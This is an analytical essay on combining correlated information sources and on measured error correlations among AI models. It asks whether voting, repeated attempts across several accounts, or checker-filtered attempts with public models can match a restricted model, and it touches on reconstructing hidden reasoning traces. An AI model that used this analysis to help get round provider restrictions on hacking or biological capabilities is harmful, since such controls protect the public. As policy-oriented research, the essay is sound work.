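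Combining sources cancels a shared disturbance only if they respond to it by different amounts. Two equally noisy sources get equal weights at any correlation below 1, so nothing cancels. For unequal sources, increasing the correlation r raises the variance of the combined estimate until r reaches s₁/s₂, then lowers it. In theory, perfect correlation would reduce the variance to zero. If one reading had twice the error of the other, for example, doubling the more precise reading and subtracting the noisier one would give the exact answer. Nisius points out that this never happens with real experiments, because each has some error of its own.

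Cancelling also requires an accurate value for the correlation. If someone uses the weights for a correlation of 0.9 when the true correlation is 0.5, the combined variance is 1.98, about twice that of the precise source alone. Those weights do worse than the precise source alone whenever the true correlation is below about 0.77. For the same reason, *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements* (2013) treats an accurate estimate of the correlation as essential when correlations are high. A plain average is safer in this respect because computing it doesn't require knowing the correlation.

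### Messages that are too short

Sometimes each source has a perfect record but the channel is too narrow to send all of it. David Slepian and Jack Wolf found the exact limits for this case in 1973. Let one sender hold a string of symbols X and another hold a related string Y. Neither sender can see the other's string. They send R₁ and R₂ bits per symbol to one receiver, who can recover both strings if

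R₁ ≥ H(X|Y),
R₂ ≥ H(Y|X),
R₁ + R₂ ≥ H(X,Y).

H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X given Y, as before, and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about both together. Cappellari (2007) notes in *Distributed Source Coding Using Continuous-Valued Syndromes* that the required total is no larger than if one sender held both strings.

Suppose X is a string of fair coin flips and Y is a copy in which noise flips each bit with probability 0.11. Each string alone has an entropy of 1 bit per symbol. Someone who knows one string can work out the other from the positions of the flipped bits, which have an entropy of −0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89, or 0.5 bits per symbol. The two strings together therefore have an entropy of 1.5 bits per symbol. Two channels, one for each string, can just carry both if each is capped at 0.75 bits per symbol, although neither could carry its string alone. If the caps are equal and below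 0.75, their total is too small for full recovery. A cap below 0.5 on either channel also prevents full recovery, even if the other channel has no cap.

The senders can save bits without conferring. Suppose X and Y are three-bit strings that differ in at most one place. Y is 101, and its sender transmits it in full. X is 100, but its sender transmits only which of these four pairs contains it: 000 or 111, 001 or 110, 010 or 101, 011 or 100. That takes two bits instead of three. The receiver learns that X is 011 or 100, and because 011 differs from 101 in two places, X must be 100. This always works because the two strings in each pair differ in all three places, so only one of them can be within one place of Y.

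Cappellari describes practical codes that extend this idea to long strings. Engineers took decades to develop them, because Slepian and Wolf had proved that good codes exist without showing how to build one. The guarantee also requires the senders to know the joint distribution of X and Y, which in the example means knowing that noise flips 11% of the bits. The limits apply to long blocks of symbols, as Jana states in *Unified Theory of Source Coding*, a general treatment of separate senders with one receiver.

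For rate limits, the more serious condition is that the senders choose their messages to help the receiver, which a provider that caps its channels is not trying to do. Suppose each channel in the coin-flip example returns 750 of every 1,000 bits. If both leave out the same 250 positions, the receiver learns nothing about them. If they leave out different positions, the receiver can fill each gap in X with the corresponding bit of Y and be right 89% of the time, which leaves about 27 errors in 1,000 bits. The Slepian–Wolf limits describe the best any scheme could do, and an actual pair of capped channels may do much worse.

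The limits also apply when someone wants only X and can get Y freely elsewhere. They then need 0.5 bits per symbol from the channel that carries X, half of what they would need without Y. A provider that considers only its own channel when setting a cap would overestimate the protection by a factor of two.

### Observers who can't confer

Slepian and Wolf's receiver wants the senders' own strings, but more often the senders have only noisy observations of what the receiver wants. Toby Berger, Zhen Zhang and Harish Viswanathan named this the CEO problem in 1996. A chief executive wants to follow something she can't observe, such as a competitor's decisions. Her agents each observe it with independent noise, can't communicate with each other, and share a fixed total number of bits for their reports. *Optimized Data Rate Allocation for Dynamic Sensor Fusion* (Jung, Pedram and colleagues, 2021)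 describes the problem as finding how accurate her estimate can be for a given total rate.

If the agents could meet, a large team could average away nearly all the noise and spend its bits on describing the result. Berger and his colleagues showed that agents who can't meet do much worse. For signals made of discrete symbols, even an infinite team can't bring the error arbitrarily close to zero at any finite total rate, because each agent, working alone, can't tell signal from noise and uses part of its report to describe noise.

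The cost is easy to calculate when the signal and the noise both follow normal distributions with variance 1. To reach a mean squared error of D, a very large team that can confer needs ½ log₂(1/D) bits per reading in total. A very large team that can't confer needs

½ log₂(1/D) + (1/D − 1)/(2 ln 2).

For an error of 0.1, that is 1.7 bits with conferring and 8.2 bits without. For an error of 0.01, it is 3.3 bits with conferring and 74.7 bits without.

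A limit on the team's total rate is therefore quite restrictive, but a limit on each agent's rate is not if the executive can hire more agents. With no limit on their reports, she needs 99 agents to reduce the error to 0.01. If each agent can send only 1 bit per reading, she needs 134, about a third more, assuming ideal coding over long blocks.

Shared noise would protect the signal far better than the cap does. If a quarter of each agent's noise variance came from a disturbance common to all of them, the error could never fall below 0.2, no matter how many agents the executive hired or how much they sent. This limit is the floor from the averaging formula, in a different setting.

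Spreading a fixed budget over every available source isn't always best either. Jung and colleagues simulated networks of sensors that track a changing quantity and looked for the lowest data rates that met a given accuracy target. As they loosened the target, their method cut off more sensors entirely. Exact answers are scarce even for such well-behaved systems. In *Rate Lower Bounds for Multi-Sensor Networked Control*, Li, Tanaka and Kim (2026) derive lower limits on the rates that several sensors need when they report separately to one controller. They note that few results exist for this setting and that their limits may not be tight.

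### Which assumptions language models break

Combining channels to recover a signal requires that the channels share the signal, that their errors or viewpoints differ, and that we know how their views relate. For phone sensors, the shared signal and much of the relationship follow from physics, but for language models all three conditions have to be established case by case.

Papoulis's theorem and the optimal weights both assume that a channel's output is a linear measurement of one underlying signal. A model's answer is not such a measurement, so there is no frequency limit for calculating how many answers are enough and no determinant for testing whether two models differ in the right way. Averaging two computer programs also can't be expected to produce one that runs. The averaging formulas apply to models only when the outputs are numbers, such as scores or probabilities. They can also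 serve as a rough guide for choices from a fixed list, subject to the caution about majority votes.

Unlike STAG's two sensors, two models may not both carry the relevant signal. If a provider restricts a model because it can find software flaws that others can't, the weaker models may each contribute nothing towards finding a particular flaw, in which case combining them doesn't help. Repeated requests to one model produce varied answers rather than copies like the two accelerometer streams, but the average of those answers converges on the model's typical answer, which may be wrong.

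Such a consistent mistake is easy to miss because it may not show up as correlation. Nisius's weights assume unbiased sources, whose errors average out to zero over many repetitions. If every source is too high by the same amount b, the average will also be too high by b, even if the sources' random errors are uncorrelated. Models that learned the same misconception from similar training data would behave like this on the questions it affects. Researchers can detect the misconception by comparing the models' answers with known correct answers across many questions, but not by repeating the same question.

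Knowledge of the relationship may be the hardest to get. Najeeb and colleagues could train STAG because they had recordings that contained the missing readings. By analogy, someone trying to reconstruct hidden reasoning traces would need example traces paired with their visible outputs, either from the restricted model or from one that behaves similarly.

Mutual information limits how much the visible outputs can reveal about a hidden reasoning trace, even if the relationship between them isn't linear. But the Slepian–Wolf rates assume long sequences of independent draws from a known joint distribution. Nobody has a formula for the joint distribution of a model's traces and answers, and a single trace is one draw.

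Finally, averaging is the wrong model for tasks where the user can check the answer. Someone who wants a program that passes a set of tests can try every candidate and keep one that works, so they need only one candidate to be right. In the example of the three judges and 100 questions, when all three were wrong together on the same 8 questions, the majority was right on the other 92, and no judge was right on those 8. When each pair was wrong together on a different 8, the majority was right on only 76, but every question had at least one judge who was right. The effective number of sources was two in both cases, but a user who can check answers would do better with the second panel, despite its less accurate majority.

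## How correlated AI models' answers are

AI models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. How similar they look depends on the task and the measure, and each of the four common measures leaves something out. None of them directly shows whether one model can do what another can't, which is what matters most for a restricted capability.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

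Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measures how often they picked the same wrong option. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

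The data came from two public leaderboards, which compare models on standard tests. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, and when two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. There, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% expected from random choice.

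Models that err independently can still agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose one wrong option attracts 70% of all errors and the other two attract 15% each. When two such models are both wrong, they would pick the same option 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or about 54%, of the time. Models may also favour an option because of its position in the list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allowed for this by using each model's own wrong answers, reshuffled, as a baseline. GPT-4.1 and several Claude models still seemed to share some confident errors on a graduate-level science test, but the comparison covered only 46 questions, and not every result was statistically significant.

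More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. Kim and colleagues estimated that, other things equal, two models from the same company agreed 2.2 percentage points more often on HELM than two from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often. On Hugging Face's leaderboard the two effects were closer, at 6.6 points for a shared company and 5 for accuracy.

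Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that covers all the questions, including those that only one model misses. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and err independently, both are right on 64% of questions and both pick the same wrong option on another 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3), so they agree on 65.3%. If they instead agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. Models that err independently score 0. When a model's probabilities for the options are available, the measure uses them instead of the final choice, which distinguishes a near-tie from a confident answer.

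Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both test collections. Their correction for chance agreement also assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, so it can overstate similarity in the same way as the simpler measure.

Flawed questions may explain part of the trend. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that give the right answer count as making the same mistake. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

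### What averaging would gain

The averaging formula uses the ordinary correlation between errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured it for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models. Each model gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The three pairs of models had correlations of 0.822, 0.748 and 0.742, an average of 0.771. Some outcomes were probably in the models' training data, but removing the 27% of questions suspected of this raised the average only slightly, to 0.781.

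At a correlation of 0.771, three models are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.771), or about 1.2, independent ones. Adding more models can't raise that above 1/0.771, or about 1.3. These figures assume a plain average of models with equally large errors, and the limit also assumes that any added model would be as similar to these three as they are to one another.

The formula also leaves out shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points, so their average forecast was about 11 points too high. The Brier score, the mean squared error of a set of forecasts, was 0.161 for Claude and about 0.18 for each of the others. Spiro's figures imply that an average of the three forecasts would score about 0.150, 7% better than Claude alone. The Metaculus community scored 0.084.

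The correlation alone can't establish Spiro's conclusion that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise", because both errors in a pair contain the same outcome. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters who know nothing pick their forecasts independently at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The shared outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to each error, and each forecaster's guesswork contributes 0.04. Their errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, which is higher than the models' 0.771, so a high correlation doesn't show that forecasters share misconceptions. The formula still correctly implies that averaging would gain little, since no average of such forecasts removes the uncertainty about the event.

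A similar problem affects a calculation in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), which finds that five models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. Each model voted on whether a software package was relevant to cryptography. The calculation compares how much the number of "yes" votes varied between packages with how much it would vary if each vote had an 8.2% chance of being "yes", whatever the package. This method would count five perfect models as one, because they would agree on every package.

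For right-or-wrong answers, researchers usually score an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0, then calculate the correlation. This avoids counting agreement on correct answers as a shared mistake, but it treats two different wrong answers as the same. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation could raise that number to at most about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

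In this test, an answer was "wrong" if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. For half of the items that all nine models missed, the models' answer was "contradiction" and most annotators disagreed.

### Similar text and shared errors

Many requests to AI models have no single right answer, so researchers measure how close two answers are in meaning. A separate embedding model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction as vectors and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

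*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some of the overlap was word for word. For example, when asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

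These figures are far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that unrelated responses score, partly because two answers to one prompt share a topic and usually a style. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalyzed responses from 43 of the original models and sorted them by idea. Responses that expressed different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief, still had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Two answers with different ideas would therefore score at the lower end of the range between models.

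Between 20% and 32% of these different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-prompt pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, so some of the sameness is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses used a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has collected a matching set of human answers, so it isn't clear that the models are less varied than people would be.

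Similar writing is a poor guide to whether models make the same errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models from 20 providers, using about 190,000 responses to open-ended prompts and ten sets of questions with definite answers. To account for wrong options that many models choose, it measured shared errors against how often other models gave the same wrong answer to the same question. For models of a given accuracy, differences in meaning between their open-ended responses were almost uncorrelated with how often they shared wrong answers (a correlation of −0.019).

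Tieman and Markou had more success with a measure based on file compression. A compression program saves space by exploiting patterns, so two texts built in similar ways take up less space compressed together than apart. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance is

[C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)]/[the larger of C(x) and C(y)].

They then removed the part of this distance they could predict from the texts' length and mix of characters. They call the remainder inferred generative-process diversity, although it describes patterns in the text, not how a model works inside. More diverse pairs of models shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, with accuracy and meaning held fixed. The relationship was weak, with an average correlation of −0.216, and it weakened further to between about −0.11 and −0.13 with better embedding models.

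The practical gain was modest too. When panels of five models chosen for this kind of diversity answered by majority vote, they got 11.4 of every 100 questions wrong, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable panels. Tieman and Markou suggest that the gain is small partly because there is little diversity among today's models.

### Several accounts, sibling models and rival providers

A person with several accounts for one model gets repeated samples from that model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how correlated the errors in such samples are, using 2.51 million answers from 15 publicly downloadable models. The models gave rough estimates of quantities for 529 questions, and the error was the number of powers of ten by which an answer missed. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.906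 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. Thirty answers from one model were equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty answers with the correlation found between different models would be equivalent to 1.65.

Averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced the error by 1.7%. The answers varied independently around the model's typical answer to each question, but that typical answer was often off by a factor of ten or more. Making the sampling more random changed the error of the average by at most about 1%.

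The correlation between repeated answers depends on the questions. It fell to 0.733 on a small set about counting objects in containers, where answers ranged only from 13 to 382. The models were also small, and Fortuna and Bertalanič had switched off their extended reasoning. Answers from a stronger model that reasons at length might vary more between attempts.

Users can also get more variety by changing the request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried several wordings, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective wordings, the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, though the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise.

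Switching models helps more than repeating a request, but it seems to matter little whether the second model comes from the same provider. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a mixture of standard tests and on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions. Hossain and colleagues measured errors among AI judges choosing the better of two answers. The table gives the average error correlations. Figures are comparable only within a row, because the tasks and types of error differ between rows.

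| Study and task | Same model, repeated | Different models, same provider | Different providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, rough estimates | 0.91 | No clear difference from other pairs | 0.59 for all pairs of different models |
| Chen, mixture of tests | Not measured | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | Not measured | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, judging answers | Not measured | 0.40 (Gemini models) | 0.42 |

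The judges' errors were less correlated when the models differed in strength than when they differed in provider. When Hossain and colleagues paired a leading commercial model with a weaker downloadable one, the error correlation was only 0.07. But the weaker models also made more mistakes, and a panel that mixed leading and downloadable models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok models.

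Stronger models don't always make the same errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks. The errors of the two best performers, a Claude and a Gemini model, had a correlation of 0.12, while a cluster of weaker models averaged 0.90. This was one small set of tasks, but the result is a reason not to assume that a correlation measured on one kind of work holds for another.

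### What one model gets right and another doesn't

Error correlation limits how much averaging models' answers can help, but it is a poor guide to whether one model can answer questions that another misses. Suppose two models each miss 20 of 100 questions, and 11 of those misses are shared. Their error correlation is 0.44, so the two count as about 1.4 independent models when their answers are averaged. Yet each correctly answers 9 questions that the other misses.

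Now suppose a strong model misses 5 questions, and a weak model misses the same 5 and 15 more. The correlation is 0.46, almost the same as before, but the weak model can't correct any of the strong model's mistakes. A provider that restricts its strongest model hopes that its public models resemble this weak model. An average correlation over a whole benchmark can't confirm this, because it doesn't identify the tasks that matter, which are those the restricted model can do and the public ones can't.

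Correlations between pairs also don't determine how often a whole group fails. The panels of three judges described earlier are one example, and Chen proves that it can happen with any group of three or more models. In a test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, every model missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The gap is uncertain because only 17 problems fall in this group, but in this test the correlations made the models look more complementary than they were.

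Even so, different models succeed on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the best of Chen's 15 models was right on 85% of questions, and at least one of the 15 was right on 97%. Luck could account for much of that 12-point gap, since most of these questions have ten options. If the other 14 models guessed independently, at least one would be right 77% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁴). Real models' guesses overlap, so the figure would be lower, but the gap can't all count as knowledge. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without giving any options, every model failed on the same 12.7% of them.

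Goel and colleagues provide better evidence that a weaker model can have knowledge a stronger one lacks. They trained large models on the answers of smaller models that had already been trained on the same task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. For comparison, they also trained the large models on the correct answers, which raised accuracy from 75.1% to 86.3%. The small models correctly answered a further 2.9% of questions that these large models still missed. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, but large models trained only on the small models' answers got 42.2% of these questions right without having seen them in training, so some of the small models' extra knowledge probably carried over. The large models also improved more on tasks where their errors had initially been less similar to the small models' errors.

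## Whether several available models add up to a restricted one

A customer who can't get a provider's strongest model can still ask several weaker ones, or ask one of them many times, and then has to get one good answer from the complete answers that come back. If a test can identify a right answer, only one of them needs to be right. Otherwise, the usual method is to take a vote. Whether weaker models can replace a stronger one therefore depends heavily on whether such a test exists.

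### Letting the models vote

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right and the weakest got 57.7%. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%, which beat the average model's 74.6%, but each of the four best models did better alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

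If the models had erred independently, a majority of 15 voters with an average accuracy of 74.6% would have been right about 98% of the time. But they tended to miss the same questions, and models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Kim and colleagues reported a comparable figure of 60%, though the two may not measure quite the same thing. When most errors fall on one wrong option, it can easily get more votes than the right one.

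A user could reach the 98.4% only by picking, for each question, a model that happens to be right, and anyone able to do that would already know the answers. Manrique and colleagues conclude that no way of combining the answers can recover this figure without outside information. They tested only a simple majority vote. Giving more weight to the stronger models might have done better, but choosing the weights also requires some evidence about which models to trust.

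Guessing also inflates the figure, as it probably did in Chen's test of 15 models. If 15 people who knew no law guessed independently, at least one would be right on 98.7% (1 − 0.75¹⁵) of four-option questions. The models were not guessing throughout, since all 15 were right on 95 questions. But on 22 questions only one, two or three models were right, fewer than the average of 3.75 that blind guessing would produce. Without those 22 questions, the share that at least one model got right falls to 91.1%, barely above Gemini's score alone. Some of the 22 may reflect real knowledge in one strong model, so the true figure probably lies between 91.1% and the original figure.

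Picking an option is also easier than writing an answer. When the same models answered other legal questions in their own words, none scored above 0.451 out of 1 for factual correctness. A user seeking restricted help generally needs a written answer.

Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 attempts by a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time, while the most common answer was right on 45% of problems. Voting helped this much because a right answer that appears in 30% of attempts still wins if no wrong answer appears in more than 20%. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so over half of the vote's successes came from problems that the model usually got wrong.

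The vote stopped improving after about 64 attempts. With enough attempts, the winning answer is the one the model gives most often, and if that answer is wrong, more attempts only make the wrong result more certain. The right answer appeared at least once on 88% of the problems, so someone with the answer key could have solved nearly twice as many problems as the vote did from the same attempts.

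### Trying many times and checking

Suppose a model completes a certain task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one therefore succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Coverage is the average of this over all N tasks, each with its own success probability pᵢ:

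coverage(k) = (1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k].

With p = 0.05 and a cap of 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Five accounts with the same cap allow 100 attempts and raise the chance to 99%. Independence is a fair assumption here, because when Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions with the same model, a problem's success rate hardly varied beyond what chance would produce. An attempt from a second account is therefore as likely to succeed as another from the first. One account capped at 20 attempts a day reaches the same 99% in five days, so pooling accounts mainly saves time.

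If p is zero, (1 − p)^k stays at 1 and adding accounts doesn't help. The formula therefore has to be applied to each task before averaging the results. Suppose p is 0.1 on half of the tasks and zero on the rest. The average success rate is still 5%, but coverage is 44% after 20 attempts and can never exceed 50%.

In practice it is difficult to show that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is zero. If a model fails 256 times in a row, we can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 1.2%. If p is really 1%, 500 attempts would produce at least one success 99% of the time. A restricted model with p = 0.5 might need two attempts on average where a public model with p = 0.001 needs a thousand. For tasks like these, capping attempts on the public model provides real protection, because 20 attempts would succeed only 2% of the time and 100 attempts about 10% of the time.

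Coverage usually grows more slowly than the example with a single p suggests, because early attempts solve the easy tasks and leave the hard ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) and Bay and Yearick both model this by letting the success probability vary across tasks. The share of unsolved tasks then eventually falls in proportion to k^(−α), where α depends on how many very hard tasks there are. If α is 0.5, five times as many attempts cut the unsolved share by only 55%. In the example with a single p, the same increase cut it from 36% to 0.6%.

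*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the measure, usually called pass@k, to HumanEval, an early coding benchmark. In 2024 Brown and colleagues applied it to many more attempts, drawing 10,000 per problem from Meta's Llama 3 models. The table shows Bay and Yearick's reanalysis of that data, with their own results for the smaller model in the last row.

| Problems and model | Attempts | One attempt right | Vote right | At least one right |
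|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic, Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| School arithmetic, Llama 3 70B | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics, Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 27% | Not measured | 98% |
| Competition mathematics, Llama 3 70B | 10,000 | 48% | Not measured | 98% |
| Competition mathematics, Llama 3.2 1B | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

With enough attempts and an answer key, the 8-billion-parameter model solved as many competition problems as the 70-billion one, and twice as many as the larger model solved in a single attempt. Part of this may be luck, because many answers are short numbers and one of 10,000 attempts can reach the right one through faulty reasoning. The problems also had known solutions, and even the small model nearly always had some chance of solving them, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that a weaker model cannot do at all.

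More recent work finds the same gap between producing a right answer and picking it out. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that, on a hard set of geometry problems, increasing the attempts from 8 to 16 raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but raised the accuracy of the answer chosen by a trained selector only from 37.9% to 38.0%. A larger model increased coverage by 2.8 percentage points but the accuracy of the chosen answer by only 0.6, which was within the margin of error.

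A better single-attempt score doesn't guarantee better coverage either. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that further training can make a model more reliable on its first attempt but reduce the number of tasks it solves within 256 attempts.

### How good the checker has to be

Computer code suits this method because tests can screen the candidates. Formal proofs suit it even better because a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, accepts only valid proofs. Legal opinions and business strategies have no such check. The user can ask another model to judge the candidates, but that model may be wrong about the same things as the models that wrote them.

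The checker has to be very reliable when right answers are rare. Suppose p, the chance that an attempt is right, is 0.05, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it will accept about five right answers and about five wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only half the time. If p is 0.001, a thousand attempts yield about one right answer and about 50 wrong ones that pass. Adding accounts increases both numbers in proportion, so an accepted answer is no more likely to be right. Software tests have this weakness too, because a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests.

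But the checker needn't be a restricted model. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested how well models judge proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, which a proof assistant can't read. When smaller downloadable models checked each proof with several specialised prompts, they performed about as well as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompts were tuned on one model but helped the others too, so much of the original gap between the smaller and leading models seems to have come from how they went about checking. Even a checker as good as a leading model isn't necessarily reliable enough to sift thousands of attempts.

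Long tasks are harder still. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a checker of finished work may not help in choosing among unfinished attempts. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each right half the time, it needs 1,024 complete attempts on average to succeed once. With a checker that could judge each step as it was completed, it would need only about 20 attempts at single steps. The value of extra attempts therefore depends on how early mistakes can be detected.

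A computer can detect within seconds whether an input crashes a program, so much of the search for software flaws can be checked automatically. But testing a proposed laboratory method in biology may take days of skilled work. Repeated attempts with a public model should therefore weaken a restriction on hacking help faster than one on biological help, provided the public model has some chance of success and the provider doesn't block the requests.

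### Mixing different models at the same cost

With a checker, splitting attempts between different models can solve more tasks than giving them all to one model. Suppose model A succeeds with probability 0.1 per attempt on half of the tasks and never on the rest, while model B succeeds at the same rate on only the other half. Twenty attempts per task by either model alone give a coverage of 44%. Ten attempts by each give 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

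When no checker is available, researchers have tried having a model merge the answers. In *mixture of agents*, several models each propose an answer and another model, the aggregator, writes a new one from them, sometimes over several rounds. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reports that this method beat having a model choose the best proposal, and that proposals from different models worked better than repeated proposals from one.

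Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenged the second finding in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. Their method, Self-MoA, takes all the proposals from the single best model. It did 6.6% better than the mixed version on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, and 3.8% better on average across other tests, including mathematics and coding. Adding weaker models made the proposals more varied but lowered their average quality, and the loss usually outweighed the gain. Li and colleagues also found that mixing helped in some situations, so the disagreement is partly about how close in quality the models have to be.

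Models can also be combined before they finish writing. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) merges the probabilities that several models assign to possible texts, and reports consistently higher accuracy than the best single model. The method needs these probabilities, but many commercial providers return them only in part or not at all. This restriction on output detail is a minor success, because it largely limits this way of combining models to those that people can download and run themselves.

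*Diversity over Scale* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) describes an experiment in which five downloadable models, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters, worked to improve a shared program over 200 rounds. In each round, every model wrote a new version, an automatic scorer ran them all, and the best one replaced the shared program if it scored higher. The models also saw one another's recent crashes. The tasks were 22 machine-learning competitions, and the table shows how much of the starting program's error each arrangement removed.

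| Models | Error removed | Cost per competition |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models together | 38.1% | $1.42 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, the best of the five, alone | 27.6% | $0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.4% | $0.58 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 41.4% | $1.90 |

The group comfortably beat the 70-billion-parameter model, but that was a weak baseline, since it did no better here than the 8-billion-parameter version. Against Qwen 3.5 9B, the group won 13 of 20 competitions, which could easily be chance. The group also wrote five times as many programs and cost over three times as much. Nananukul and Kejriwal didn't test whether the best of three Qwen 3.5 9B runs would have done as well for the same money. The group's practical advantage was that nobody had to know in advance which model was best.

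In a second task, the models had to speed up a program for a simulated processor. None of the five improved it by even 0.01% alone. Together they cut its running time by 11.1% when told only whether a version was correct, and by 8.3% when also told which check had failed. Qwen 3.5 122B cut it by 30.5% with the simpler feedback and not at all with the more detailed feedback. This was a single task with one run per arrangement, but it is an example of a group doing what none of its members did alone. Nananukul and Kejriwal also cite a finding by Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) that a mix of leading models beat a single one on an equal budget, a comparison most studies of this kind leave out.

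### Against the next generation's best model

In June 2026 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released Fugu, a model trained to pass work to other companies' models. The stronger version, Fugu-Ultra, can divide a request into up to five steps, assign a model to each and decide which earlier results that model receives. Its pool included Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Sakana AI left out Claude Fable 5 and Mythos Preview because neither was publicly accessible. Fable 5 was under export controls, and Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected customers. Fugu was therefore a nearly direct test of whether available models can match restricted ones. The scores below come from Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026).

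| Benchmark | Fugu-Ultra | Best of the three models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.2 | 88.5 | +4.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 73.7 | 69.2 | +4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.1 | 78.2 | +3.9 |
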